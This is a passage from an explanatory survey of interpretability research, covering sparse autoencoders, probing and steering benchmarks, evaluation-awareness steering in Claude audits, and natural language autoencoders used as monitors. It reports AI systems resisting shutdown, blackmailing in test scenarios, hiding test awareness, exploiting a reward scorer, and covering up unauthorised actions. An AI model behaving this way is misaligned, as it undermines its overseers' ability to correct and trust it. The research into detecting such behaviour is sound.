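The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. When the autoencoder reconstructs a feature of strength 1 with coefficient $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the coefficient is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer versions avoid this by keeping only the $K$ largest coefficients (TopK), or by setting coefficients below a learned threshold to zero and penalising the number that remain (JumpReLU).

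A sparse autoencoder computes each coefficient starting with a dot product, as a linear probe does for its score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore treat the autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. They also apply Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns. The encoder's weights $e_i$ are a filter that detects a feature, while the decoder's direction $d_i$ is a pattern, which better describes how the model represents that feature.

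### Four differences from PCA

PCA solves a simpler version of the problem that sparse autoencoders are trained on. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that PCA gives the smallest reconstruction error if the encoder and decoder are both linear. Sparse autoencoders add a ReLU, a sparsity penalty and a larger number of features.

| | PCA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most the number of dimensions | Chosen by the researcher, often many times the number of dimensions |
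| Angles between directions | Always 90° | Any |
| Coefficients for one activation | Almost all differ from zero | Almost all are zero |
| Uniqueness | The data determine the result, apart from signs and ties in variance | The result also depends on the random start, the number of features and the penalty |

The last row casts doubt on the idea that the autoencoder's features are the model's own. Repeating PCA on the same activations gives the same components, but Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite them for the warning that one autoencoder's features may not be a complete list.

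PCA also loses nothing if a researcher keeps every component. A sparse autoencoder nearly always leaves an error, partly because its encoder makes only one pass. In the example, simple projection halves the strengths of features 1 and 2 when both are present, so an encoder that used it would rebuild the activation at half its proper length. A slower search could find better coefficients. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the weaker, single-pass encoder because a powerful search might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

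### From 512 neurons to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues did much to make sparse autoencoders central to the field with their paper on a one-layer transformer. The model's MLP block had 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of the block's activations, and looked most closely at a set of 4,096 features. Many of these seemed to have a single meaning, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

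It was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work in a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then available to the public. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

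According to Anthropic, one feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when researchers turned the feature up, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge.

To steer in this way, they set the feature's coefficient to a fixed value $\alpha$, rebuild the activation, and add back the reconstruction error. The error cancels, so the whole procedure reduces to

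$$h \rightarrow h + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i .$$

If the coefficient is 2 and $\alpha$ is 10, this adds $8d_i$. It is activation steering with a strength that adjusts to each token, and the autoencoder supplies the direction.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature's name fits its strongest activations best. Templeton and colleagues report that almost all of these occur on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

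### Probing on 113 datasets

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an autoencoder's, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether an autoencoder's features help with a practical task. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and saved each text's activation at the last token.

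Each sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied to the activations, including logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a researcher would get better results if she could use sparse autoencoder probes alongside other methods. For each dataset, she would try every available method, keep the one that did best on validation data, and then use it on new data. This avoids comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with a single baseline, which would be unfair because the best of many attempts can win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, she would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average result would be slightly worse than without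 these probes.

The researchers expected autoencoders to help more when data was poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, the autoencoder probes had no advantage under any of these conditions. The probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

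One of those tests was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all, although a description such as "mentions of living rooms" would suggest that it was.

An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on the last token 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% without the change. But when the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern throughout the project, in which promising results disappeared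 once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

The features did help find mistakes in the data. In a well-known set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often conflicted with the labels, which often looked wrong. Three language models judged whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the regression had learned from the faulty labels. But the regression's conflicts with the labels also pointed to mislabelled sentences, so a researcher could have found the problem without an autoencoder.

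### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results in 2025 for a task that matters to developers, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The test prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

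An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the ordinary probe to be the one that picked up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap between the two probes.

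Part of the reason is that the autoencoder lost information. An ordinary probe trained on the rebuilt activations had an AUROC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for new ones.

A feature may also fail to activate on some examples of its concept, because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature represents things that occur together. Suppose the model's activation on a text about dogs has an "animal" part and a "dog" part, each of strength 1 and perpendicular to each other. Representing them with two separate features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them, with a coefficient of 1.41, incurs a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training may therefore produce an "animal" feature that is active for every animal except dogs. This is called absorption, and Smith and colleagues list it among the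 known flaws of sparse autoencoders. A probe that relied on this feature to detect animals would miss dogs.

Sam Marks, who has used sparse autoencoders to edit classifiers, objected that the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about sparse autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable features, he argued, probes on a few of them might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. His objection is fair for the result with 20 features, but it doesn't apply to the test on reconstructed activations, where the probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept. Marks himself counts poor reconstruction as a reason to think less of sparse autoencoders in particular.

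These results, together with failures elsewhere, led DeepMind's team to give the method a lower priority. But the autoencoder had also helped them find flaws in their data. Early on, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably made the ordinary probe look better than it would have without the autoencoder's help.

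### AxBench

Both studies were about detection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested PCA, mean differences, probes, sparse autoencoders and prompting on detection and steering. It used 500 concepts from the published descriptions of autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, and tested each method at two layers of each model.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers. The methods that need training data used these 144 examples. The detection test used new texts, some of which contained related words in a different sense. In the steering test, the Gemma model answered ten everyday instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. A language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to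 choose the strength and the other five for the final score.

They combined the three scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores 2, 2 and 0, which gives 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
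| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, jointly trains one direction for detection and steering. The mean difference beat the sparse autoencoder at both tasks, and it takes only a subtraction to compute. The probe's direction detected concepts about as well as the mean difference but steered much worse, which fits the earlier distinction between filters and patterns.

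PCA was unlikely to find the concept in this design, because centring the positive examples removes what they share. Wu and colleagues report that including the negative examples made no significant difference. The texts covered many subjects, so the concept was probably seldom the largest source of variation.

The two rows for autoencoder features suggest that the published descriptions were a large part of the problem. Choosing features with labelled examples instead of by description raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so a feature that detected the concept usually existed under another description. Wu and colleagues accept that their result partly reflects the quality of the descriptions. However, the features chosen with labelled examples were no better for steering.

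The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914, so a high score is weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model.

### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) argue that the wrong features were used for steering in AxBench. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce it. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary". Turning it up far enough made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer promoted the word "hair", and turning it up by a suitable amount made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

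Arad and colleagues tell such features apart by multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives a list of the tokens the feature should promote. They then turn the feature up while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and measure how likely those tokens become. This measure, called the output score, requires one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. Features with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and few of them responded to the tokens they promoted.

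They repeated AxBench's steering test on the larger model and kept only the features with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA (light retraining of the model) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
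| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the gain appeared before they filtered any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this earlier gain. Filtering then raised the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The scores for the other methods come from the original study and might also have risen if those methods had been rerun. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, whereas the other methods were scored on all the concepts. For the concepts left out, the filter only warns developers not to use the feature.

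More recent work supports the view that the choice of feature matters. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. Steering with these features came close to LoRA on AxBench's measure but still did worse than prompting. Prompting also improved, perhaps because "baseball" is a clearer instruction than many of the original descriptions.

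Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline included Arad and colleagues' output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Features that matched a tag well usually also steered the model towards it, which is surprising because detection and steering were only weakly related in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen's study and Arad and colleagues' study disagree about which step matters most, although both used Gemma 2 and the same family of autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen still call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model and recommend it more for research than for products.

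*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering did not improve steadily as more top-ranked SAE features were added, whichever existing ranking method was used. Beyond some number, features with little or harmful effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Looking for something unknown

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think they come from tasks, such as probing and steering, in which the researcher specifies the concept in advance. Simple methods can then use labelled examples of that concept. An autoencoder has an advantage when the researcher is looking for concepts she doesn't already know.

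In one example, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines to learn what makes people click on them. They picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe each one. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. The same method, applied to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, showed that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that stressed environmental sustainability.

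An unreliable feature can still suggest a useful hypothesis. Once a researcher suspects that headlines about protest attract readers, she can label the headlines and test the idea without the autoencoder. That test would be valid even if the feature missed half the headlines about protest, whereas a monitor built on the feature would miss half of them too.

The study of Claude's internal steps by Lindsey and colleagues is another example. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. A probe for "rabbit" could have found this too, but only if a researcher had thought to test for that word.

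DeepMind's question marks are another case of discovery, but researchers can also make discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to find that, in a dataset for telling human from AI writing, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, saw that it responded most to punctuation, and reached the same conclusion. They acknowledge that the autoencoder still has the advantage of being able to list differences between the two groups separately, since a probe gives a single direction that may mix several of them.

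Marks thinks sparse autoencoders are most useful for controlling a concept that researchers know about but can't isolate with data. He and his colleagues had a classifier that used gender as a shortcut when judging short biographies. They removed the shortcut by switching off features that looked related to gender, without using any examples that separated gender from the correct answer. Others later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but still argues that few other methods could solve a harder version.

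Discovery is also hard in practice because there are so many features to read. If 50 features are active at each token, a 500-token reply gives 25,000 coefficients, many of them about punctuation or particular words. In June 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which are trained on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation. A whole reply then has only one set of active features.

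An ordinary sparse autoencoder and a turn-averaged version were both tested on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model wrongly answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a larger set of turns and preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. Given only the features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, which often contained specific words from the text.

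Anthropic describes these results as preliminary. They compare one sparse autoencoder with another, so they don't show whether PCA or a clustering algorithm would also have found the wrong answer from the same averages.

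## Is a complete explanation still the goal?

Sparse autoencoders raised the hope that researchers could split a whole model into understandable parts and work out how the parts interact. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both lowered the priority of that aim and turned to narrower safety problems. Nobody has shown that a complete explanation is impossible, and some researchers think the prospects have improved.

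### The case for full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reveal a model's inner workings and let developers diagnose problems before release. He bet strongly that this would exist within 5–10 years. Anthropic set a more modest target, that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Meeting that target would not require a complete explanation, just as a doctor can find a tumour without explaining the whole body.

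Amodei argues that developers can't rely on a model's behaviour to reveal deception, since a deceptive model would hide it. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Similarly, developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works. If they could see how the model's safeguards work, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

Tests also give limited evidence about rare failures. If a model passes a million tests drawn at random from real requests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three requests in a million. Over a billion requests, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures. If people start making a new kind of request, the calculation doesn't apply to it.

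Knowing the mechanism could help with those new requests. Suppose a coding agent never deletes a user's files without permission during testing. It might check for permission every time, or only when the prompt looks like a test. Both mechanisms produce the same test results, but with the second, the agent may delete files without permission in real use. A researcher who had traced the circuit would know which mechanism the agent used.

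Part of the aim from the start was to anticipate the safety problems of models that nobody had built yet. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering might help with this, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

However, the argument requires an almost complete explanation. If an account covers 99% of what a model does with ordinary text, the missing 1% may include the part that responds to an unusual request. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, far more than the about 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

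### Are circuits the wrong level?

Zou and colleagues, who named representation engineering in 2023, think researchers should start with representations spread over many neurons rather than with circuits. They accept that circuits can explain simple mechanisms, but expect complex behaviour such as lying to be easier to understand through these representations.

"Representation Engineering" borrows a comparison from the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer. One school of neuroscience, named after Charles Sherrington, explains thought by the connections between particular neurons and the signals they exchange. Another, named after John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons, and treats a single neuron as important mainly because it contributes to such a pattern. Higher-level explanations are also useful in physics. For example, an engineer can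 predict the pressure in a gas tank from its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas, without tracking individual molecules.

The comparison with brains is imperfect, though, because neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons at once, whereas researchers can read and change every activation in a model. Amodei points out that data on artificial networks are much easier to collect. The two approaches also overlap. Attribution graphs are circuits made of representations, because the features they connect are directions.

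Dan Hendrycks (one of Zou's co-authors) and Laura Hiscott criticized the field more broadly in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a very large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also point out that one promising method after another has disappointed, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders.

In response to the worry about size, Amodei argues in his essay that even partial interpretability is useful, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. AI systems already label features, so people don't have to interpret every feature themselves.

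In the newest reply to the poor record, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames the early failures on old architectures and weak tools. When he and his colleagues first studied the last layer of the image model InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, he finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also withdraws the car example that he and Olah had found and that appeared in *Zoom In*. The network had seemed to store its car feature among dog neurons so that later layers could recover it, but he now reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination.

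Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, Hendrycks and Hiscott could still be right that a complete explanation would be too long for a person to understand. A large model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, and labeling each one would not explain what they compute together. Cammarata wants AI agents to run experiments on a large scale, but they might produce an accurate explanation that no person could read in full. Whether that would count as success depends on what the explanation is for.

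### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers removed one component, others compensated, which made causal tests hard to interpret. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the long reasoning and multi-step tool use of newer models.

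Meanwhile, models had begun to cheat on tasks, recognise when they were being tested and resist being shut down, so researchers could study these problems directly.

The team now starts from a goal, such as finding hidden motives in future models, and chooses a "proxy task" that measures progress on a model available today. For example, one group trains a model to have a secret goal, and another group tries to discover it. A proxy task can also test understanding. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model deceives people can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception.

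The team came to prefer measurable tasks partly because it regretted how it had evaluated sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 working on them and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given improvement would allow a researcher to do. The team learned much more from tests on practical tasks.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing or steering. Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a "really boring technique" that works.

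One investigation explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer environment that contained a shutdown script, and it sometimes disabled the script to finish the problems. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's reasoning, they found that it was confused because it couldn't both complete the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

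Another project used steering to study reasoning models, which are trained further to work through problems in writing. A reasoning model's predictions differed most from those of its base model at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where it went back over its work. The researchers suspected that the base model could already do this but was bad at judging when. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to add a steering vector for going back over the work. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This supports the idea but doesn't explain how the reasoning model decides when to go back.

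*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this change of course, calling the new approach "quietly broken". It describes pure mechanistic interpretability as a slow bet on benefits that nobody can specify in advance, and a task chosen beforehand could easily miss such benefits. Google DeepMind's team argues that long-term research usually advances through shorter steps, and that exploration without a time limit can waste many months. The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss every lie told more carefully.

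The team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. Few researchers had stopped in 2025. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* put the number of full-time researchers in that area at 100–200, while the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the number for pragmatic interpretability at 30–60.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its audit

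Google DeepMind's main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the result might not predict what it would do in real use.

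Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for this evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. The best vector came from a single contrastive pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the work put into them. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

This showed that the 0% could not be taken at face value. The model behaved worse when its activations were changed, even though the scenarios stayed the same. Changing the activations was also quick, whereas writing tests realistic enough to fool a capable model is hard.

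But 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The team only partly suppressed evaluation awareness. If the vector worked in half the runs and had no side effects, the rate without any awareness would be 16%. If half the misbehaviour was instead a side effect of disturbing the activations, the rate would be nearer 4%. The scenarios were also deliberately extreme, so neither figure would apply to ordinary conversations.

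Several other vectors stopped the model from writing that it was in a test but did not lead to blackmail. Perhaps the model still recognised the test and only stopped mentioning it. Or perhaps the vector that did lead to blackmail also changed something else, such as how cautious the model was. A researcher can't settle this by choosing the vector that produces the most misbehaviour, because she would be selecting for the result she was supposed to measure.

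The experiment didn't explain how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests or how that recognition improved its behaviour. Google DeepMind's team concluded that partial understanding can be enough. It seems to be enough for discovering that a safety test had become unreliable, but it would not be enough to certify that the model was safe.

### Anthropic's new priorities

A year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of description and continues basic research on how training shapes their behaviour.

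Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning only in their activations, monitors will have to examine those activations.

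The other pressure came from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators needed to find out what had led a model to act as it did, and soon enough to fix the problem.

Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to use monitors based on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. So at the start of December 2026, Anthropic had not reached the goal that Amodei set for 2027.

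### Turning activations into text

A probe outputs one number for one question. *LatentQA* describes a way to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about a second model's activations. The training needs activations for which the right answer is known. Researchers can get these, for example, by telling the second model to discuss quantum mechanics and saving its activations from the conversation that follows. They then train the first model to answer a question such as "What will the assistant talk about?" from the activations alone.

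This works only for properties that researchers can control or label. A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether the first model represents the user as Russian, the second model may answer "yes" because the question mentions being Russian.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems. A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes each activation in words instead of feature coefficients. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

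1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description $z$.
2. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and produces an activation $\hat h$.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make $|h-\hat h|^2$ small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller still.

Suppose the activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The reconstructor produces $(0.8, 0.6)$ from the description "a recipe in French", a squared error of 0.08. It produces $(1, 0)$ from "a computer program", a squared error of 0.8. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like "a recipe in French".

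The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h-\hat h|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,|h-\bar h|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean error of 0.4 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.1, the FVE is 0.75. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

This reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser from straying too far. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving.

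### Checking the descriptions

One danger is that the two models develop a private code in which "French", for example, means something else. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation, though it appeared nowhere in the text. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. A reader can check statements about the text against the original, but this doesn't work for statements about what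 the model intends.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of those statements by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference between the two resulting activations. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Adding a vector for "mouse" could have promoted the word without affecting any plan, so they tried a less direct edit. In another test, a prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user asked for odd ones. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used,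 but the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and didn't recur when they used Anthropic's public interface.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs of evaluation awareness that Claude did not put into words. They appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. When the researchers made eleven tests more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them.

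Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the measure in the expected direction. However, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser read, which weakens this evidence because the verbaliser may simply have described the vector. The percentages also don't measure how strongly Claude suspected a test. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than Claude's own writing did, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

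In an auditing game, an AI agent had to find out why a specially trained version of Claude behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in every recipe. The model was exploiting what it had learned about flaws in the system that scored its answers. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data found this cause in 12–15% of attempts when they had the text tool, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the odd model, so some of its descriptions may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights rather than the activation it was reading. Such descriptions would still be useful to an auditor, but they would be weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment.

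The clearest practical success, which the researchers could confirm independently, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

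All this takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. In October 2026, Anthropic described a much simpler method, the J++ lens. It measures how small changes to an activation affect what comes later in the model, averages these effects over many texts and leaves out the noisiest groups. This produces one linear map per layer, which translates an activation into a list of words. The lens can't explain those words in a sentence, but this also leaves less room for fabrication.

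Even a correct description doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. In one test, Claude had to use a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the question. Both results contributed to the final answer, but Claude's own calculation had the stronger influence.
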